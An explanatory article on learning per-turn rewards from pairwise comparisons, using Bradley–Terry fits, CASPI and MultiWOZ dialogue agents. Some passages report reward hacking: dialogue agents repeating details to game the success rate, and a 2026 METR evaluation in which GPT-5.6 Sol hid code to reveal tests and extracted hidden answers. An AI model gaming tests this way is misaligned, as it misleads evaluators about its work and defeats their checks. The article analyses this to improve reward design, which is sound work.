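# Learning reward functions from pairwise comparisons when the evaluation metric is too coarse

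## Why a success rate is a poor training signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Developers have to supply that reward as a number. In a video game, they can often use the running score. For a program that books train tickets or repairs software, they usually have only a metric that scores the finished job, such as the share of attempts that succeed. Such a metric is a poor training signal, so one family of methods compares finished attempts in pairs and fits a reward for each step to the results.

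### Basic terms

The program that learns is the *agent*. At each step it is in some *state* (in a dialogue, everything both sides have said so far, plus the results of any database search) and it takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses, a probability for every possible action in every state. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, and a *turn* is one action of the agent within it. The *return* from turn t onward adds up the rewards still to come:

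G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at turn t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

*Policy-gradient* methods run the policy, record the return G_t that followed each action a_t, and shift the policy's parameters to make actions with high returns more probable. In the classic version, REINFORCE, the shift is the average of G_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to action a_t in state s_t. Dialogue researchers turned to these methods because they need only a number for each episode, not a formula for how that number came about. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modelling Hierarchical Structure between Dialogue Policy and Natural Language Generator*, supervised learning needs a differentiable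 loss, and a success rate is not differentiable.

Many training schemes also subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, and keeps the agent close to its original fluent behaviour. A popular recent method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The agent attempts the same task several times. To score each attempt relative to the group, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to everything the agent did in that attempt.

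### A train booking and its scores

An agent that books train tickets might ask which day the user wants to travel, offer a train, book it, and say goodbye. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2022), in *[CASPI] Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue*, discuss a four-turn booking of this kind. They identify the third turn as the key to its success, consider the second also rich in useful information, and find that the fourth contributes least.

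Their example comes from MultiWOZ, the data set on which much of this research runs. It holds a little over 10,000 written conversations between two people, one playing a tourist and the other a clerk at an information centre. Each tourist has a goal that covers one to five of seven domains (trains, hotels, restaurants and so on), and a conversation runs to at most 13 turns. Researchers score an agent on this data with four numbers:

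- *Inform rate* is the share of dialogues in which the agent offered a suitable entity, such as a train on the right day.
- *Success rate* is the share in which it also answered everything the user asked for, such as the price and the travel time.
- *BLEU* measures how many short runs of words the agent's replies share with the replies of the human clerk, and stands in for fluency.
- The *combined score* is (inform + success) × 0.5 + BLEU.

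An agent with an inform rate of 90.29, a success rate of 86.59 and a BLEU of 14.08 therefore gets a combined score of 88.44 + 14.08 = 102.52.

Such a metric can be *coarse*, giving one score per episode without showing which turn was responsible for it. It can also be *incomplete*, leaving out something people want from the agent. Fixing one of these faults may do nothing to fix the other.

### What a coarse metric does to training

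Suppose the booking succeeds and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end and 0 at every earlier step. Without discounting, all four turns get the same return. With γ = 0.99, the value Wang and colleagues used, the returns differ slightly, but in the wrong direction.

| Turn | Agent's action | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the day | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Offers a train | 1 | 0.980 |
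| 3 | Books it | 1 | 0.990 |
| 4 | Says goodbye | 1 | 1.000 |

The goodbye gets the most credit because it is closest to the reward. GRPO does not help, because it gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. If two of eight attempts end in a booking, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each turn gets +1.73 in a successful attempt and −0.58 in a failed one. A sensible question about the travel day therefore becomes less likely whenever the agent later books the wrong train.

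Over enough episodes these errors average out. The agent says goodbye after both failures and successes, so the updates on that turn roughly cancel, whereas it books the right train mainly in successes, so those updates add up. A coarse metric therefore leaves the policy gradient correct on average but noisy, and reducing the noise takes more episodes. *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about REINFORCE and adds that the noise is worst when the agent has many actions to choose from. A dialogue agent that picks its words one at a time chooses from a vocabulary of more than 30,000. Most dialogue researchers also train on a fixed set of recorded conversations, so they can seldom collect more episodes.

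Imitating the human clerks does not solve this problem. Ramachandran and colleagues observe that imitation weights every turn equally. Because nearly every conversation contains a goodbye, pleasantries can take up more of the training than bookings do.

A reward that arrives only at the end is also *sparse*, and an agent that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. If an episode succeeds only when all T turns go right, and each turn independently goes right with probability p, then the agent receives a reward with probability p^T.

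| Turns | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | about 2 in 3 |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | about 1 in 4 |
| 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 1 in 194 |

For the four-turn booking at p = 0.5, a GRPO group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 40% of the time. At 13 turns, this falls to about 0.1%. In the other groups every attempt fails, so the rewards tie and the update is zero apart from the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021) state the general result in the first version of *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* that the chance of meeting a non-zero reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the episode.

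This arithmetic underestimates how often agents succeed in real dialogues, because an agent that misses the day can ask again. Agents also usually have some training before reinforcement learning begins. The model that Wang and colleagues trained had a success rate of 62% on MultiWOZ after imitation, before any reinforcement learning. For dialogues of this length, then, dividing the credit for a success is a bigger problem than finding one. For tasks of fifty or more steps, both problems are serious.

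### What an incomplete metric leaves out

MultiWOZ's success rate depends on whether the requested details appear in the agent's text, regardless of how the text reads. Wang and colleagues show the consequence in a conversation with an agent that treated every word as an action and learned from the success rate. The user names a day and an arrival time for a train journey. The agent replies with the train's identity number and price, then repeats both, and does much the same in its next turn. Repetition is an easy way to make sure that no requested detail is missing.

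This agent's success rate was 86.59%, higher than the 82.70% of the human clerks whose conversations make up the data. But its BLEU score was 14.08, while a rival that had only imitated the clerks scored 23.15 with a success rate of 73.40%. BLEU is a rough measure because a good reply in different words scores badly, though the printed conversations also suggest that this agent's replies were poor.

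LAVA, a later dialogue agent whose reward was also the success rate, fits the pattern. In the comparison by Ramachandran and colleagues, it had the highest success rate of the earlier systems, 81.80%, and the lowest BLEU, 12.03. Ten people rated replies for fluency and fit with the conversation, and they gave LAVA low marks. Ramachandran and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit gaps in its reward, but they inferred this from the scores and did not test it. LAVA still had the highest combined score of the earlier systems, because its lead on inform and success outweighed its low BLEU.

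Ramachandran and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with being the first to argue that dialogue metrics are "under-specified" as rewards. The word has caused some confusion because Wang and colleagues objected both that the success rate is coarse, since it stays at zero until the dialogue ends, and that it is incomplete, since it tracks only the requested details. Ramachandran and colleagues use the word mostly for coarseness. A year before Wang and colleagues, Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) had used it differently in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, to mean that pass/fail feedback does not distinguish an agent that succeeded on purpose from one that succeeded by accident. Accidental successes do not carry over to new cases.

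Wang and colleagues' remedy shows why the two faults should be considered separately. They added a second reward from a language model, which scores each word by how probable it is after the previous word. The agent now gets feedback at every word, so the reward is no longer sparse, and the feedback covers readability, which the success rate left out. But a fluent goodbye scores as well as a fluent booking, so the second reward doesn't help identify which words contributed to the sale.

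The gain was also small. With the success rate as its only reward, their own agent reached a success rate of 84.20% and a BLEU of 18.51. With the language model added, the best balance was 84.70% and 18.85. Most of the improvement over the repetitive agent seems to have come from another part of their design, which separates choosing what to convey from choosing the words.

### Rewards written by hand

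When designers supplement a coarse metric with hand-written rewards, the agent maximises those rewards. For example, if it earns one point for asking the day and two for offering a train, it can keep asking about the day to collect more points.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this in 1998, when they trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a distant goal. It was very unlikely to reach the goal by chance, so they also rewarded it for moving towards the goal. They did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. If the reward were one point per metre of approach, a loop that went 30 metres towards the goal and 30 metres back would earn 30 points every time. With a matching penalty for retreat, the loop would earn nothing. The mistake is obvious once someone has seen the circles, but there are many more ways to make a similar mistake when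 rewarding a booking agent.

Designers of dialogue systems have mostly kept their hand-written rewards simple, for this reason or out of convenience. A common reward gives 20 points for success and subtracts one for each turn, so the four-turn booking earns 16 and a four-turn failure earns −4. The deduction encourages short conversations, but it is the same for useful and useless turns.

Even this simple scheme needs somebody to decide whether the dialogue succeeded, which can be hard. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) describe a paid test user who is told to get a restaurant's phone number and address, forgets about the address, and leaves content. The automatic check records a failure even though the user reports a success. Su and colleagues therefore trained a statistical model on users' judgements to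 estimate from the course of a dialogue whether the user would call it a success. The system asked the user only when the model was unsure.

In a telephone service for restaurants in Cambridge, the reward model asked users to rate 454 of 2,550 training dialogues. In the later part of training, users rated 90.9% of dialogues as successes, compared with 87.1% for a system that accepted every user's rating as correct. However, the model was biased towards predicting success, and it recognised only about half of the 204 dialogues that users rated as failures but that it had not asked about. This early learned reward still gave a single judgement of each dialogue, and the fixed deduction per turn did not show which turns mattered. Su and colleagues wrote that a reward focused on task success may be too simple for many commercial uses.

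### Pass marks in current evaluations

Agents now write software in addition to booking trains, and their metric is typically whether the finished program passes a set of automatic tests. Two evaluations from 2026 show that what a pass-or-fail result leaves out can matter a lot.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs.

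| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR regards none of these figures as robust. It adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication; METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

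METR used these tests only to evaluate a model, but they would be dangerous as a training reward because they record whether a run passed, not how. Rewarding each turn separately would not help, since a reward that correctly credited the turns that led to a pass would give a high score to the turn that extracted the answer.

Tests can also fail work that deserves to pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from public Python projects, and a model solves one if its change to the code passes tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the whole set, not counting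 any faults among the other 362.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One suite imports a function by a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem's description covers a single bug, but its tests check the repair of three. An agent trained on these scores would lose reward for doing what the description asked.

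A pass could also mislead. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks, presumably because these were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description did not specify.

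OpenAI's own models compete on SWE-bench Verified, but an outside research institute, Epoch AI, broadly agrees with its judgment and labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page for it. OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

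## How comparisons become a reward function

A metric that scores only whole episodes still shows which of two episodes came out better. Researchers therefore look for a reward function whose total over an episode is higher for the better episode in each pair. An action that appears mostly in the better episodes, such as booking the right train, then gets a high reward.

### The Bradley–Terry model

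To fit rewards to comparisons, researchers need a formula for how likely one episode is to beat another. The usual choice is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a score u, and the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(u_B − u_A))

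Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. An item that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Elo chess ratings work on the same principle.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the model the form that deep reinforcement learning uses. In place of a single score for each item, they used the sum of the rewards for its steps:

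R(A) = r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

A neural network computes r from the state and the action. Earlier researchers also learned rewards from comparisons, but on small problems or with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds, and the same formula applies to whole episodes.

Training then adjusts the network to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one pair is

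L = −μ · log P(A beats B) − (1 − μ) · log P(B beats A)

The label μ is 1 if A won, 0 if B won and ½ for a tie. The loss is small when the model gave the actual result a high probability.

People sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This keeps the predicted chance of either answer from falling below 5%, so one mistake adds at most about 3 to the loss. Without the assumption, a mistake on a pair whose predicted reward sums differ by 10 would add about 10.

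The formula has no discount factor, so a reward counts the same wherever it falls in the episode. The formula also depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward therefore changes nothing. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to a mean of zero before training an agent on them.

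### How a turn gets its reward

For one comparison between A and B, a small step of gradient descent raises the reward of every turn in A in proportion to μ − P, where P is the predicted chance that A wins. It lowers the reward of every turn in B by the same amount.

Suppose the agent attempts the train booking twice. Both times, it asks for the day and ends with a goodbye, but it offers and books a suitable train in attempt A and an unsuitable one in attempt B. A wins the comparison, so μ = 1. If all rewards start at zero, P = 0.5 and each turn's reward changes in proportion to 0.5.

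| Action | Change from A | Change from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Offers a suitable train | +0.5 | | +0.5 |
| Offers an unsuitable train | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Books the suitable train | +0.5 | | +0.5 |
| Books the unsuitable train | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Says goodbye | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The goodbye received the most credit under a discounted end-of-episode reward, but now it receives none. This pair is not enough to separate the credit for the offer from the credit for the booking. To separate them, the data must also include an attempt in which the agent offers a suitable train but fails to book it.

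The table assumes that the two goodbyes are the same action in the same situation, which is only roughly true for a neural network. Ramachandran et al. and Feng et al. give the network the user's goal, the agent's action and the *belief state*, a summary of what the user has asked for so far. Two goodbyes to users with the same request therefore have similar inputs and get similar rewards.

As the predictions improve, P approaches μ and the changes shrink. A win predicted at 90% moves the rewards a fifth as much as one predicted at 50%. As in REINFORCE, credit can be assigned only by averaging over many episodes, but here the averaging happens in a supervised fit, which can reuse the same recorded episodes many times.

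### Hard and soft labels

In the booking example, the label records only that A won. This is a *hard label*. If a metric has already scored both episodes, developers can use a *soft label* that also reflects the size of the scores. Ramachandran and colleagues use

μ = M(A) / (M(A) + M(B))

where M is their training metric, inform + success + λ·BLEU. (With λ = 2 this is twice the combined score.) If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75.

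Hard and soft labels lead to different fits. Under a hard label, each update is proportional to 1 − P, which never quite reaches zero. If A always beats B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between R(A) and R(B) grows, and its final size depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large values. Under the soft label, the gap stops growing once P reaches 0.75.

Developers also choose a *link function* φ, which turns a sum of rewards into a positive number:

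P(A beats B) = φ(R(A)) / (φ(R(A)) + φ(R(B)))

With φ = exp, this is the Bradley–Terry model above. Ramachandran and colleagues also tried the identity, φ(R) = R, and found that it worked best. The identity requires positive sums, so they keep the reward for each turn between 0 and 1.

The identity link also changes how credit is spread across turns. Each turn in A changes in proportion to (μ − P) / R(A), and each turn in B in proportion to −(μ − P) / R(B). For a turn that appears in both episodes, the two changes cancel exactly only while R(A) and R(B) are equal. Once they differ, the shared turn moves slightly in the direction set by the episode with the smaller sum.

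### What a perfect fit recovers

For a given soft label, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when P = μ. Suppose the network fits every pair perfectly. With the identity link,

R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)) = M(A) / (M(A) + M(B)), so R(A) / R(B) = M(A) / M(B)

If chains of comparisons connect all the episodes, then R = c·M for some positive constant c. The summed reward equals the metric up to a scale factor. With the exponential link,

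exp(R(A) − R(B)) = M(A) / M(B), so R(A) − R(B) = ln M(A) − ln M(B)

With the exponential link, the summed reward R equals ln M + c, where M is the metric and c is a constant. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the identity link makes R(A) three times R(B), while the exponential link makes R(A) larger than R(B) by ln 3, or about 1.10.

The choice of link can change which agent looks better. Suppose one agent always scores 1, while another scores 2 half the time and 0.25 the other half. The second has the higher average metric, 1.125 compared with 1. But its average logarithm is −0.35, compared with 0 for the first, so training with the exponential link would favour the first agent.

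The metric is also a sum of per-turn contributions under the identity link but a product of per-turn factors under the exponential link. A product may suit a task in which one bad turn ruins the whole episode. But a product of positive factors can't equal zero, so an episode that scores zero would need an infinitely negative reward. Under the identity link, that episode can have a reward of zero on every turn. If both episodes in a pair score zero, the soft label is undefined.

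Soft labels also depend on where the metric's zero is. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference between the episodes unchanged, but the label falls from 0.75 to 0.52. With the exponential link, the target gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.09. A ratio of scores makes sense for a success rate, where zero means nothing succeeded, but not for a metric with an arbitrary zero.

In practice, the fit is also imperfect. The network may be unable to produce turn rewards that add up to the metric, especially if the belief state omits something from earlier in the conversation that affects the outcome.

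### What labels from a metric cannot add

The target for the summed reward is a function of the metric, whichever link developers choose. Comparisons computed from a metric can therefore spread its information over the turns, but they add no information about aims the metric doesn't measure.

For example, if the metric is the success rate, two successful bookings both score 1, even if one is in clear prose and the other is as repetitive as the conversation that Wang and colleagues printed. The label is then 0.5, so a perfect fit gives both episodes the same total reward. The learned reward may be much less sparse than the success rate, but it doesn't encourage an agent to write well any more than the success rate does.

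An imperfect network might favour one of the two styles by chance, but the labels give no reason to expect that it would be the better one. Ramachandran and colleagues add BLEU to the metric, which brings in some information about wording, but a developer could improve the metric this way without using comparisons. If people compare the episodes, however, their choices can reflect things that no automatic score measures.

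### How much a hard label conveys

A hard label computed from a metric has no noise, because the episode with the higher score always wins. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noiseless comparisons, even in unlimited amounts, carry only ordinal information, meaning which return is higher. Comparisons with the random errors of the Bradley–Terry model also carry cardinal information, meaning how much higher it is.

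Errors help us estimate the reward gap between A and B because their frequency depends on its size. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 3, or 1.10. At 95%, it is 2.94. If they always prefer A, any sufficiently large gap fits the data.

Ranking outcomes is enough to pick the best of several finished episodes, but not always enough to choose between policies whose results depend on chance. If the best, middle and worst outcomes have returns of 3, 2.5 and 1, an agent should choose a guaranteed middle outcome over a 50/50 gamble between the best and the worst, which averages 2. If the returns are 10, 2.5 and 1, the ranking is the same, but the gamble averages 5.5 and is the better choice.

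Because returns are sums, hard labels on many episodes can still narrow down the rewards. If an episode with one correct booking beats an episode that has three useful questions instead but is otherwise identical, the booking must be worth more than the three questions together. But hard labels waste information when exact scores are available. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pair of solutions whose scores differ by 0.01 gets the same label as a pair whose scores differ by 10.

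Zhang and colleagues train agents on planning problems such as choosing which customers to visit, and in what order, on a limited budget. They give more weight to pairs with a larger gap in reward. In the version they use, the loss for the correct order has a weight of 1 + λd, and the loss for the opposite order has a weight of 1. Here d is the pair's gap divided by the average gap in the batch, and λ sets the strength of the weighting.

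This has much the same effect as a soft label, because the total is lowest when the predicted chance that the better solution wins is (1 + λd) / (2 + λd). With λ = 1, this target is 2/3 for a pair with an average gap and 4/5 for a pair with three times the average gap. Unlike the ratio M(A) / (M(A) + M(B)), it does not change if every score rises by 10.

Zhang and colleagues report better results with weighted comparisons than with unweighted ones on four kinds of planning problem. They apply the loss directly to the agent's policy, without a separate reward function. Their theory does not guarantee a higher return.

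### Ranking several episodes at once

Feng and colleagues extend the comparison from two episodes to any number N, so that each training step uses more information. They adapt two methods from *learning to rank*, the field that trains systems such as search engines to put items in order. Let S_i be the metric score of episode i and J_i the sum of its learned turn rewards. Their first objective, RewardNet, turns both into shares of a total and compares the shares:

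L_RewardNet = −Σ_i p_i · log q_i

p_i = S_i / Σ_k S_k  and  q_i = Φ(J_i) / Σ_k Φ(J_k)

Here Φ is either the exponential or a power, Φ(J) = J^p. With two episodes and p = 1, RewardNet is the soft-label loss of Ramachandran and colleagues with the identity link. By the same derivation as for pairs, Φ(J_i) is proportional to S_i at a perfect fit, so the exponential recovers the logarithm of the metric plus a constant, and a power p recovers the metric's p-th root up to a scale factor.

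The second objective, RewardMLE, uses only the order of the scores. With the episodes sorted from best to worst, it maximises the probability of that order under the *Plackett–Luce model*, which generalises Bradley–Terry to rankings:

L_RewardMLE = −log Π_i [ Φ(J_i) / (Φ(J_i) + Φ(J_(i+1)) + … + Φ(J_N)) ]

The first factor is the chance of choosing the best episode from all N, the second is the chance of choosing the next best from the rest, and so on. With two episodes and the exponential function, this is the hard-label Bradley–Terry loss.

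Like other hard-label losses, RewardMLE keeps falling as the relative gaps between correctly ordered episodes widen. If three episodes have Φ values of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the correct order has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If the values are 100, 10 and 1, the probability is 0.82.

Feng and colleagues suggest that RewardMLE may be more robust to inaccurate scores. Suppose three episodes have true scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, but a measurement error raises the middle one to 1.3.

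| Episode | True score | RewardNet target | Score with error | RewardNet target with error | Rank in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3 |

The error shifts all three of RewardNet's targets but leaves the ranks, and so RewardMLE's loss, as they were.

Ranks are more sensitive than raw scores to small errors when scores are close. If two episodes score 1.00 and 1.01, a tiny error can reverse their order and give RewardMLE a wrong label, while RewardNet's targets barely change. This matters for dialogue because Feng and colleagues rank by the combined score. Two dialogues that both fully succeed differ in that score only through BLEU, yet RewardMLE gives their order the same weight as the order of a success and a failure. Which objective is more robust therefore depends on the size of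 the errors relative to the gaps between scores.

### When to compare and when to fit the score

If a metric gives every episode a number, developers could skip comparisons and fit the sum of the turn rewards to that number by minimising the squared error. A perfect fit would recover the metric. Soft labels with the identity link also recover it, up to scale, so any advantage of pairing must come from how the two methods behave with limited data and imperfect models.

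Christiano and colleagues tried both methods on tasks where they knew the true reward. Comparisons worked much better in simulated robotics, probably because reward sizes varied widely, but neither method was consistently better in Atari games. Later studies found that comparisons worked better for mathematical reasoning and for rating speech quality, while a study of ranking methods found that either could do better.

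Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, offer a theory of when each method works better. They study a problem simpler than dialogue. A system is given a *context*, such as a prompt, and chooses one response. The training data contain several responses to each context, with a numerical score for each response. *Value regression* fits the scores, while *value difference regression* fits the difference between the scores of two responses to the same context. Lee and colleagues judge each method by its *regret*, the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted model rates highest instead of the best one.

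They assume that the average score has two parts:

score(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

Suppose the score of response a in context x is f(x, a) + b(x), where the model can learn f but b can take any form. For example, an easy prompt may raise the scores of all responses to it. Because b(x) is the same for every response to a given context, it doesn't affect which one is best. Value regression still has to fit b(x), and if the model is too simple to do so, trying to fit it can distort the estimate of f. Taking the difference between the scores of two responses to the same context cancels b(x).

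Fitting all these differences gives the same result as subtracting each context's average from its scores and predictions before the fit. GRPO similarly subtracts the group mean. In train booking, the context would be the user's goal, and b(x) would capture how hard that goal is. b(x) cancels only if both attempts have the same goal. The formulas in Feng et al. allow each episode to have its own goal, so a dialogue may win a comparison partly because its user asked for less.

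When the model chooses from a finite list of candidate functions, difference regression does better in theory than value regression. The error bound for value regression includes a term for the part of the scores that no candidate can fit. This term does not shrink with more data, and it is absent from the bound for difference regression. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression keeps making poor choices even with very many contexts, while difference regression finds the best responses with near certainty.

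For linear models, which add up weighted features of the context and the response, neither method is always better. Differencing removes the bias from b(x) but discards information in the absolute scores, which can raise the variance of the estimates.

In the first case, there is one context with two responses. Each response has a single feature, which is 1 for the common response and 2 for the rare one. Value regression learns the feature's weight from every observation, while difference regression learns it only from pairs that contain both responses. If the rare response makes up 1% of the data, about 2% of pairs contain both.

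In the second example, the responses are evenly balanced but a feature of the context appears only 1% of the time. Value regression has to estimate this rare feature's weight, while difference regression doesn't because the feature is the same for both responses and cancels.

These results compare upper limits on error, so they do not prove that one method does better in a given case. Lee and colleagues therefore ran simulations with 200 contexts and eight sampled responses for each. A response's true value depended on which of two sides it fell on. In each context the data favoured one side, and the researchers varied how often the other side appeared and the size of the disturbance b(x). The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of difference regression, so positive numbers mean that difference regression had lower regret. On this scale, the true value of a response is typically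 about 1.

| Share of responses from the rarer side | No disturbance | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.059 | +0.198 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.000 | +0.0002 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

With no disturbance, value regression had lower regret than difference regression at every setting, but only slightly lower unless the rarer side was missing altogether. When the disturbance was large, difference regression had much lower regret. In this simulation, then, pairing was a precaution that added little regret when there was no disturbance, as long as the data contained at least a few comparisons between the two sides. Without any such comparisons, difference regression could not identify the better side, whereas value regression could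 still infer it from scores in other contexts.

Developers usually don't know the size of the disturbance. Lee and colleagues tested a mixture of the two losses, choosing the proportions that best predicted differences in contexts held out from the fit. The mixture performed nearly as well as the better of the two methods wherever both sides appeared in the data. It did badly where one side was missing, because the held-out differences also had no information about that side.

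In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts, on subjects from general chat to mathematics and programming, and had a small Llama model write 1,000 responses to each. Three existing reward models scored the responses. The researchers then fitted linear models by both methods on 800 of the prompts and used them to choose responses for the other 200.

With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, differences gave significantly lower regret for all three sets of scores. With 512, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The advantage was inconsistent when there were fewer than 64 responses, and few developers will have that many scored attempts at every task. The experiment does not show why differences gave lower regret, because the size of b(x) in these scores is unknown.

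This theory concerns squared error on numerical differences for single responses. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry loss, and they do not study rewards summed over several turns. They ran one small test with a Bradley–Terry loss, in which the fitted model guided a search through possible steps in mathematical problems. With a linear model, pairwise training led to 16 correct answers on 100 problems and value regression led to 15. With a small neural network, the figures were 13 and 10. Each figure comes from a single run of the search, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

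## A worked case: dialogue agents trained from a success metric

Ramachandran and colleagues at Salesforce described CASPI (Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement) in March 2021 and published a revised version in 2022. CASPI is an early system that learns a reward for each turn of a dialogue from comparisons, using a metric that scores whole dialogues. It then uses those rewards to train a dialogue agent on recorded conversations.

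### Producing dialogues to compare

Human clerks wrote all the replies in the MultiWOZ conversations, so the data contain few mistakes for a reward to learn from. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore had partly trained models write worse replies. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the training conversations into ten parts.
2. For each part, train a small dialogue model called DAMD to imitate the clerks in the other nine.
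3. After each pass through the training data, have the model write its own replies for the part it has not seen, and save them.
4. Score every saved dialogue with the metric.
5. Fit a reward for each turn to pairs of saved dialogues, using soft labels and the identity link.
6. Train the final agent to imitate the recorded clerks, giving more weight to turns with a higher learned reward.

On each pass, the ten models together write a new version of all 8,438 training conversations. Early versions are clumsy, while later ones are closer to what a clerk would write. Versions that come close but fall short are especially useful because they help the reward network learn the small differences between a good action and a slightly worse one.

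The reward network scores an action, which can be the text of the reply or its *dialogue act*, a short code for what the reply does, such as requesting the day of a train journey.

The models reply to recorded user lines, not to a live user, so the user's next line stays the same whatever they write. Feng and colleagues print an example in which the human clerk tried to book a guest house and failed, but GPT-Critic, a rival dialogue agent, announced a successful booking. The user's next recorded line still asks to try another hotel. A metric computed on such dialogues cannot measure how a user would have reacted to the agent's reply.

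CASPI compares only dialogues with the same number of turns. Otherwise, a long dialogue could get a high total because every turn adds a positive reward. Feng and colleagues follow the same rule and reason that dialogues of equal length probably involve tasks of similar difficulty. The match is rough, since one user may need four turns to book a train and another four to find a museum's postcode.

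### Partial credit for success

MultiWOZ's success rate is 1 for a dialogue in which the agent answered every request and 0 otherwise. A sum of turn rewards cannot reproduce this rule, for example when the user asks for a price and a travel time and the agent can give each in a separate turn.

| Details the agent gives | All-or-nothing success | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
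| Price only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Travel time only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the price and the travel time are each worth 0 alone, their sum is 0, but the metric gives 1 when the agent provides both. The value of the first answer depends on whether the agent later gives the second, and the reward network has no access to later turns. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore replaced all-or-nothing success with the share of requests answered, which makes each detail worth 0.5 whatever else the agent does.

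This change makes the metric less coarse before any comparison takes place. Under the original rule, a dialogue that answers one of two requests gets the same success score as one that answers neither. Some of the detail in CASPI's rewards therefore comes from a better metric, which a developer could also use without comparisons.

### Rewards for the train booking

Ramachandran and colleagues print the learned rewards for the four-turn train booking. The shares below come from the unrounded rewards.

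| Turn | Agent's action | Learned reward (approximate) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the day | 0.06 | 14% |
| 2 | Offers a train | 0.13 | 29% |
| 3 | Books it | 0.23 | 52% |
| 4 | Says goodbye | 0.02 | 6% |

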